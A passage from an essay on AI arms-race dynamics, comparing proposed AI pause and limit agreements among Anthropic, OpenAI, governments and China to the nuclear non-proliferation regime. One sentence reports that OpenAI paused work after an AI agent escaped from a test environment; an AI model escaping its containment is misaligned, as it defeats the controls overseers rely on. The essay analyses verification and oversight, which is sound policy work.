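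They find that when winning is worth a lot, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead has no reason to share anything.

The paper takes its title from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries that signed as non-nuclear states gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four had enemies they feared, and help with civilian nuclear power did not address that fear.

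An AI version of the treaty would have the same limitation. The laggard would give up the most powerful technology while the leader remained free to build it, so the bargain suits a laggard that is willing to come second. A laggard that considers defeat worse than doom would be giving up its only chance of avoiding defeat. It might sign if the leader also gave up the dangerous technology, but the agreement would then be a mutual pause with some help for the weaker side.

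### The proposals of 2026

Amodei's September call to slow down would be more persuasive if outsiders could check who was complying. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk teams. They would report incidents and track figures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI. If other companies did the same, each would have more reason to believe that the others had slowed down.

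Amodei's plan offers China much less. In an essay that January, he had argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and had backed export controls on chips, according to Semafor. Since the democracies would slow down only as far as their lead allowed, China would face a more careful opponent but would still probably lose. Chinese leaders would have some reason to welcome this if they ranked doom last, because American caution would protect them too, but if they preferred doom to defeat, a safer American victory would be worse for them than a risky one.

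In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their statement that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This means they prefer a mutual pause to doom, as nearly everyone does, but it does not show whether they would rather see a rival build superintelligence safely or see everyone lose control of it.

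A shared limit does help companies that are behind, because the leader has to stop when it reaches the limit and everyone else can catch up. OpenAI also argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and says that it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a test environment. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had supported independent auditors in September, so it may be easier to agree on who checks compliance than on the other two.

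Catching up also has a drawback. If several companies are waiting at the same limit when it is raised, none has a lead it could use for safety work. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete harder when they learn they are close together.

The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit and keep racing by putting more effort into the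 second stage. Kaplan also thinks the score is easy to game. In the terms of the table above, a bad measure lowers the share of cheats that inspectors catch, even if the inspectors are excellent. Still, it is encouraging that two fierce competitors have published figures they would normally keep secret.

Governments have been vaguer. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could include both sides of the race. A week earlier, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Independent checks could make a pause easier to trust, but neither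 plan yet sets out what a country would get for agreeing to stay behind, or who would protect it from the winner. "Beneficial use" could eventually mean sharing the technology with countries that don't build it. That would help most of the world but probably wouldn't reassure a government that expected to be conquered.

### Would a pause hand China the lead?

*Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, a September 2026 Brookings podcast, takes as its title the question that every American proposal has to address. Many people think the answer is no. American companies would keep their promises because journalists, employees and courts would expose them if they didn't, but a secret Chinese project would face much less scrutiny. The companies slowing down would also be the leaders, so every month of restraint would reduce the American lead, while Chinese developers could go on copying American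 methods. If the lead disappeared and China then built superintelligence first, the United States might be unable to recover.

This is a strong argument against the United States pausing alone or relying on promises that nobody can check. It also weakens proposals that involve only American companies, because even if they all complied fully, nobody would learn what was happening in China. Leavy's objection that Anthropic's plan is a gift to China therefore has some force, although a short delay would do little harm if Parrack is right that America's main advantage is its computing power.

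The argument is weaker against an agreement that binds both countries and lets either leave as soon as the other cheats. Suppose an American official considers a Chinese victory twice as bad as extinction (L = −200) and sees only a 5% chance that China will keep its word. By the figures above, the official should still accept a pause if inspectors would catch 99% of cheating in time, but not if they would catch only 90%. The United States would probably lose ground before inspectors noticed any cheating, so the official should set a stricter standard than these figures suggest.

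China would need a reason to let the inspectors in. The United States could offer to relax its export controls, giving China more chips in return for showing how it used them. China could use the same chips to race if the deal collapsed, just as countries can misuse civilian nuclear technology. The United States could reduce this danger by supplying the chips gradually and stopping if China turned inspectors away. If it refused to sell any chips, it would have to offer something else that China wanted, and a promise that American AI will be safe is unlikely to be enough.
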